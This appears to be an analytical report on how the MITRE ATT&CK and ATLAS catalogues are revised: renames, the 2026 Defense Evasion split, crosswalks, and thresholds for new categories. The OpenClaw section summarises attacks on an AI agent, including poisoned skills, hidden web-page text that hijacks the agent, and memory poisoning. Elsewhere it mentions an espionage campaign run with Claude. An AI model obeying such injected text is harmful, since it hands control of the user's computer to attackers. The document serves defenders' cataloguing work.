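| Rename | "LLM Plugin Compromise" became "AI Agent Tool Invocation" in ATLAS | Searches by number still work, while searches by the old name find nothing new |
| Split | ATT&CK divided Defense Evasion in April 2026 | Some records need a new decision |
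| Merge | ATT&CK combined three entries on impairing defences in the same release | Software can relabel every record, but loses the old distinctions |
| Retire | ATT&CK withdrew nine techniques for industrial control systems | Software can relabel the records if each entry has a replacement |
| Restore | A mobile technique returned to ATT&CK in October 2026 | Records from the years between can't have the label |

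### Renaming, retiring and restoring

Renaming an entry does little harm if its meaning stays the same. ATLAS entry AML.T0005 is called "Create Proxy ML Model" in an older copy kept by CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, and "Create Proxy AI Model" in MITRE's July 2026 file. The number is the same in both, so records that store it don't need updating.

The change to "AI Agent Tool Invocation" also seems to have widened the category. A plugin is only one kind of tool, and an attacker can make an agent use a tool without compromising the tool itself. Old records in the category should still fit, but records that a reviewer left out because they involved no plugin may now belong in it. When a category is narrowed, the keeper has to recheck the records inside it because some may no longer fit.

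MITRE calls an ATT&CK entry that has gone out of use "revoked" if it has a replacement, "deprecated" if it doesn't, and "deleted" if it is no longer in the data. The nine industrial techniques were revoked. "Hardcoded Credentials", for example, became a sub-technique of a new entry called "Insecure Credentials", and software can follow the link from the old entry to its replacement. Deletion is the worst option because someone who finds a deleted entry's number in an old report can't look up what it meant.

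In version 20, MITRE restored the technique "Deliver Malicious Application via Other Means", which had last appeared in version 11. With two releases a year, it was missing for about four years. A chart of the technique would show it disappearing and then returning, whatever attackers were doing. Unless the keeper rereads the records from those years, the chart should mark those years as "category not available", not as zero.

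### The Defense Evasion split in 100 records

Until it was split in April 2026, the Defense Evasion category covered anything an intruder did to avoid detection. The old definition, which CISA reproduces, includes disabling security software and disguising data. Y-Security's *TA0005 Defense Evasion*, a copy from before the split, lists 47 techniques. The category was so broad that most of the accounts in Guru and colleagues' study fell into it.

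Version 19 replaced it with two tactics, Stealth (hiding from defences that still work) and Defense Impairment (breaking them). D3 Security's *MITRE ATT&CK v19 Drops April 28* explains that responders need to investigate whether the activity behind a Stealth alert is malicious, but need to contain the activity behind a Defense Impairment alert immediately.

Suppose a company has 100 old records labelled Defense Evasion. The numbers below are invented, but the treatment of each group follows D3 Security's account and Elastic's guide for users of its security software, *Remap detection rules to MITRE ATT&CK v19*.

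| Technique in the old record | Records | New tactic | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| One that moved to Stealth, such as Hide Artifacts | 50 | Stealth | Rule |
| One that moved to Defense Impairment, such as changing file permissions | 8 | Defense Impairment | Rule |
| Impair Defenses (T1562) or one of its sub-techniques | 20 | Defense Impairment, with a new technique number | Rule |
| One that moved to Execution, Lateral Movement or Privilege Escalation | 4 | As listed in the crosswalk | Rule |
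| One that is now in both Stealth and Defense Impairment | 7 | Depends on the attacker's aim | Read again |
| Exploitation for Defense Evasion (T1211) | 3 | Depends on the attacker's aim | Read again |
| None, only the tactic | 8 | Depends on what happened | Read again |

Software can relabel 82 of the 100 records, but a person has to read the other 18. For example, MITRE renamed T1211 "Exploitation for Stealth" and created T1687 for attackers who exploit a flaw to disable a defence. A record with the old T1211 label could belong under either, so someone has to check the evidence to choose between them. If the company kept the label but not the evidence, nobody can relabel the record reliably.

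Suppose the reader puts 11 of the 18 under Stealth and seven under Defense Impairment. The totals are then 61 for Stealth, 35 for Defense Impairment and four for other tactics. Now suppose exactly the same 100 attacks happen again in the quarter after the change. Stealth inherited Defense Evasion's number, TA0005, so a chart that counts records by number will look like this:

| What the chart counts | Quarter before | Quarter after |
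|---|---|---|
| TA0005, old records unchanged | 100 | 61 |
| TA0112 (Defense Impairment), old records unchanged | 0 | 35 |
| Either number, old records unchanged | 100 | 96 |
| TA0005, all old records relabelled | 61 | 61 |

Neither the 39% fall in attacks in the first row nor the new kind of attack in the second actually happened. Elastic's users can easily get such a chart because each alert stores its own copy of the category, and remapping a rule affects only new alerts. Elastic suggests searching for both category numbers, which nearly corrects the trend but misses the techniques that moved to other tactics.

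Relabelling only the easy records also distorts the trend. The earlier quarter would have 50 Stealth records and 18 unresolved ones, so Stealth would seem to rise from 50 to 61. An accurate chart would show the earlier figure as a range, from 50 to 68.

With 10,000 old records and the same proportions, the keeper would need to read 1,800, which would take 300 hours at ten minutes each. If the keeper only wants to repair the trend, a random sample of 200 is enough. Reading the sample takes about 33 hours and gives an estimate of the Stealth share of the unresolved records to within about seven percentage points, which is little more than one percentage point of the whole archive. The other 1,600 records would still lack reliable individual labels.

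### Identifiers, versions and crosswalks

A stable identifier keeps its meaning even if the entry's name changes. MITRE reused TA0005, so people didn't have to edit the searches that contained it, but those searches now return a narrower set of attacks without warning. Retiring T1562 was more disruptive but safer, because a search that stops returning new results will probably prompt someone to investigate. A catalogue's keeper should issue a new identifier whenever some of the old records no longer belong under the existing one.

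Names aren't reliable either. "Disable or Modify Tools" used to be a sub-technique, T1562.001, and is now a full technique, T1685. Its meaning has also changed, because the current definition includes blocking the signals that security tools rely on, which used to be a separate sub-technique. The number TA0005 also has two names and two meanings. A label is therefore only unambiguous if the record also stores the catalogue's version.

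ATT&CK has version numbers for the whole catalogue, for each entry and for the data format. The format can stay the same while the contents change. MITRE's *Archived Changelog* shows no format change in versions 15, 16 and 17, so software that could read one release could read the next. A reader can't tell from an entry's version number whether its meaning changed. In the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Mitigations*, a log of changes to defences for industrial systems between versions 18 and 19, many entries move from 1.0 to 1.1 with no other listed change except the date and the format version.

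A crosswalk adds to a change log by showing how to apply each change to existing records. MITRE published one for the Defense Evasion split, both as a spreadsheet and as a machine-readable file. It marks each affected technique as moved, revoked or merged. Each row of a good crosswalk gives the old label, the possible new labels, both catalogue versions and whether a person has to choose the new label.

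Crosswalks often work in only one direction. Every T1562.001 record can be converted to T1685, but a T1685 record can't be converted back, because it may have come from any of the three merged entries. Keepers should never overwrite the old label and should store the new one beside it.

Software can at least find the affected records. *Get in Sync with ATT&CK and CTID* (Bergeron and Robbins, 2025) describes an editor that compares a file of existing mappings with a chosen version of ATT&CK. The editor flags every mapping whose entry has a new number, name, description or set of mitigations, and a person then decides what to do with each one. The ATLAS team has its own copy of the comparison tool behind this editor, so a similar editor may follow for ATLAS.

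### ATLAS's 2026 data format

The July 2026 file uses version 6.0.0 of ATLAS's data format. The earlier format stored tactics and techniques inside a list of matrices. The new one has a single matrix, and software can look up each tactic or technique directly by its number. Every entry has a name, a description, creation and modification dates, and a second identifier meant for software. Techniques also have a maturity grade and one or more platform labels. Entries have no version numbers of their own, so a reader has to compare two releases to see what changed in an entry.

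The platform labels are Enterprise, Predictive AI, Generative AI and Agentic AI. A spam filter is predictive, a chatbot is generative, and an assistant that acts through software tools is agentic. Enterprise seems to cover steps that don't depend on the type of AI, such as searching technical papers for information about a victim. One technique can have several labels, so if an old attack also applies to a new kind of system, MITRE can add a label without splitting the category.

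Some entries also link to a counterpart in ATT&CK, and at least one of these links is now misleading. ATLAS still has a Defense Evasion tactic, which MITRE last modified in April 2025, and the July file links it to ATT&CK's TA0005. The link was correct in 2021, when ATLAS imported most of its tactics from ATT&CK, but TA0005 is now the Stealth tactic, which MITRE defines as hiding "without modifying security controls".

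The old link is still partly correct, because ATLAS defines its tactic as avoiding detection by AI-based security software, and hiding from a malware detector is Stealth. But MITRE has also filed "Modify AI Agent Configuration" under the tactic, and that technique's description includes attacks that switch off an agent's security features, which ATT&CK now classes as Defense Impairment. Software that follows the link will count those attacks as Stealth. MITRE could fix this by linking to both tactics or by adding the ATT&CK version to each link.

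### OpenClaw's route into the catalogue

MITRE's investigation of OpenClaw shows how quickly new evidence can reach the catalogue. Beardslee (2026), in *OpenClaw Threat Intelligence Report*, writes that the agent launched in November 2025 and became hugely popular in late January. MITRE published its analysis of four cases on 9 February. Beardslee also writes that the agent changed its name twice in four days, so a collector searching for "OpenClaw" would have missed reports that used only its earlier names, "Clawdbot" and "Moltbot".

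| ATLAS case study | Date of case | Days to publication | What researchers showed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AML.CS0048 | 25 January | 15 | Hundreds of control panels were open to the internet, exposing passwords for connected services |
| AML.CS0049 | 26 January | 14 | A poisoned add-on, or "skill", could run any code on the user's computer |
| AML.CS0050 | 1 February | 8 | One click on a link could give an attacker control of the computer |
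| AML.CS0051 | 3 February | 6 | Hidden text on a web page could turn the agent into a tool that an attacker controls remotely |

The average is about 11 days. MITRE's staff mapped each case to ATLAS's techniques, then graphed the attack paths to see which techniques recurred. Prompt injection, tool invocation and changes to the agent's configuration were the most common. Sundar describes these techniques as chokepoints that attackers rely on. Four cases are weak evidence for that conclusion, especially since all four were the work of researchers, who may prefer different methods from criminals.

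MITRE reports "seven new techniques unique to OpenClaw" but doesn't mark them in its table. At least six of the table's 14 techniques, including prompt injection and the poisoning of an agent's memory, already had entries in September 2025. The same paragraph describes all the techniques as demonstrated or used elsewhere, so by "unique" MITRE probably means that its staff first identified the seven during this investigation.

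The speed also left gaps. The table gives the same one-sentence description for three techniques (prompt smuggling, drive-by compromise and prompt injection), so they are hard to tell apart. For three others, it lists the defences as "still under investigation". Publishing with those gaps was sensible, since defenders could start testing while MITRE worked on the rest. Cunningham and Dotter credit the project with the first ATLAS "Rapid Response Report", apparently this one, and present it as a model for later incidents.

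### Frequent revision or stable categories

People who use a catalogue to find new threats want it to change quickly, but those who use it to build products, train staff or audit companies have to redo work after every change. Version 18 of ATT&CK had already disrupted the framework's detection guidance six months before the Defense Evasion split. Adam Pennington, who leads ATT&CK, called version 18 the most significant update since 2020 "in terms of breaking things", according to Inside Cybersecurity's *New threat detection taxonomy in ATT&CK framework*.

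Security products adopt new versions of MITRE ATT&CK at different speeds. In a forum post, *Cortex XDR MITRE ATT&CK v16*, one customer of the security company Palo Alto Networks complains that the company's detection product still used version 16 after version 19 came out, although the company's own threat reports used version 19. When a report mentioned Defense Impairment, the customer says, they had to choose between the old "Evasion" category and no label. Elastic's rule editor offers only version 19, so a company using it would label the same attack differently from one using the Palo Alto Networks product.

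The customer asks for updates within 90 days of each release. With two releases a year, a vendor that always took 90 days would be out of date about half the time. ATLAS now has monthly releases, so the same vendor would always be about three versions behind.

Auditors have good reason to prefer a stable catalogue. If a company reports that it tests for 80% of a catalogue's techniques one year and 70% the next, the auditor needs to know whether the company did less testing or the catalogue grew. But keeping a poor category can hide gaps in a company's defences. Before the split, a report by tactic would have shown Defense Evasion as covered even if the company was excellent at spotting disguised files but had no way to notice that an intruder had switched off its security software.

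A reasonable compromise is to change individual entries often and the categories above them rarely. ATLAS works roughly this way. It has as many tactics now as in 2021, while the number of techniques and sub-techniques has more than tripled. Training courses can teach the tactics, products can use them for long-term charts, and red teams can follow the monthly additions. Auditors can work from one named release, such as 2026.07, for a whole year.

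Changes to the upper categories need plenty of notice. MITRE presented the Defense Evasion split at its ATT&CKcon 6.0 conference in October 2025, more than six months before the release. According to D3 Security's *MITRE ATT&CK is Deprecating a Tactic*, the second new tactic was then to be called "Impair Defenses", so anyone who updated their systems immediately had to change the name again. It's safer to announce the plan early and publish the final names, numbers and crosswalk a month or two before they take effect.

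### Where ATT&CK and ATLAS overlap

ATT&CK used to leave most AI-related techniques to ATLAS, but that division is becoming less clear. ATT&CK version 19 added "Query Public AI Services", for attackers who use AI to research targets, and "Generate Content", which covers text, audio and video whether or not AI produced them. Version 20 added more techniques that MITRE describes as "AI-focused and AI-enabled". AI-enabled techniques use AI to attack other targets. The AI-focused ones presumably include attacks on AI systems, which ATLAS covers.

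Some incidents now fit entries in both ATLAS and ATT&CK. The fake video call at Arup, for example, is evidence for ATLAS's "Deepfake-Assisted Phishing". It would also fit two ATT&CK entries: the audio-visual part of "Generate Content", and "Impersonation", which version 19 placed under a new technique for social engineering. A company that adds up its ATT&CK and ATLAS records could count this attack three times.

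The existing links between the catalogues only partly solve this. In ATLAS, "Search Open Technical Databases" and two of its three sub-techniques all link to ATT&CK technique T1596. Software can convert those ATLAS labels to ATT&CK but can't reliably convert them back, because a T1596 record could match any of the three. The third sub-technique, for journals, has no link, which looks like an oversight.

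It would be clearer to give each attack one main entry, in ATLAS if it depends on the target being an AI system and in ATT&CK otherwise. Prompt injection would then belong in ATLAS and a deepfake call to an accountant in ATT&CK, though ATLAS could link to the deepfake entry. Mixed attacks would have one entry for each step. The role of AI in running an attack can go on the campaign's record. ATT&CK now has such a record for GTG-1002, the group that used Claude to run most of its espionage campaign.

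### When unmatched threats justify a new category

A keeper who creates a category for every unmatched threat will soon have to merge some categories and relabel their records. But waiting too long to create a category leaves defenders without an entry for the new threat. The thresholds below are based on judgement, not research, and a keeper should adjust them with experience.

| Decision | Suggested threshold |
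|---|---|
| Add a provisional entry | One source shows the attack working, and two reviewers agree that no existing definition covers it |
| Make the entry permanent | A second independent source confirms it, or an attacker has used it |
| Create a category above the entries | At least five entries share a feature that the existing categories leave out, with evidence from three independent sources and two products |
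| Split a category | It contains more than 30% of distinct threats, and reviewers can reliably separate the two halves |

Provisional entries can go into the next monthly release, so the stricter threshold for a category doesn't delay the warning to defenders. Requiring three sources stops one vendor from reshaping the catalogue to suit its interests, and requiring two products excludes features specific to one product.

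Before maintainers create or split a category, two reviewers should separately sort about 50 old records using the draft definitions. If their agreement (kappa) is below 0.6, the definitions need more work. The trial also gives a rough idea of how many records software could relabel and how long the rest would take to read.

The keeper should also consider whether a label would be enough. MITRE's September 2025 additions for AI agents included at least five related entries, but an "AI agent attacks" tactic would have overlapped with the existing tactics, because attackers steal passwords from agents and from ordinary computers for much the same reasons. The Agentic AI platform label lets readers find these techniques without changing the tactics.

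A keeper can test the thresholds by applying them month by month to past reports, using only those available at the time. The thresholds are too strict if they would have delayed the agent entries until long after researchers had published working attacks, and too loose if they would have created many categories that the keeper later merged or retired.
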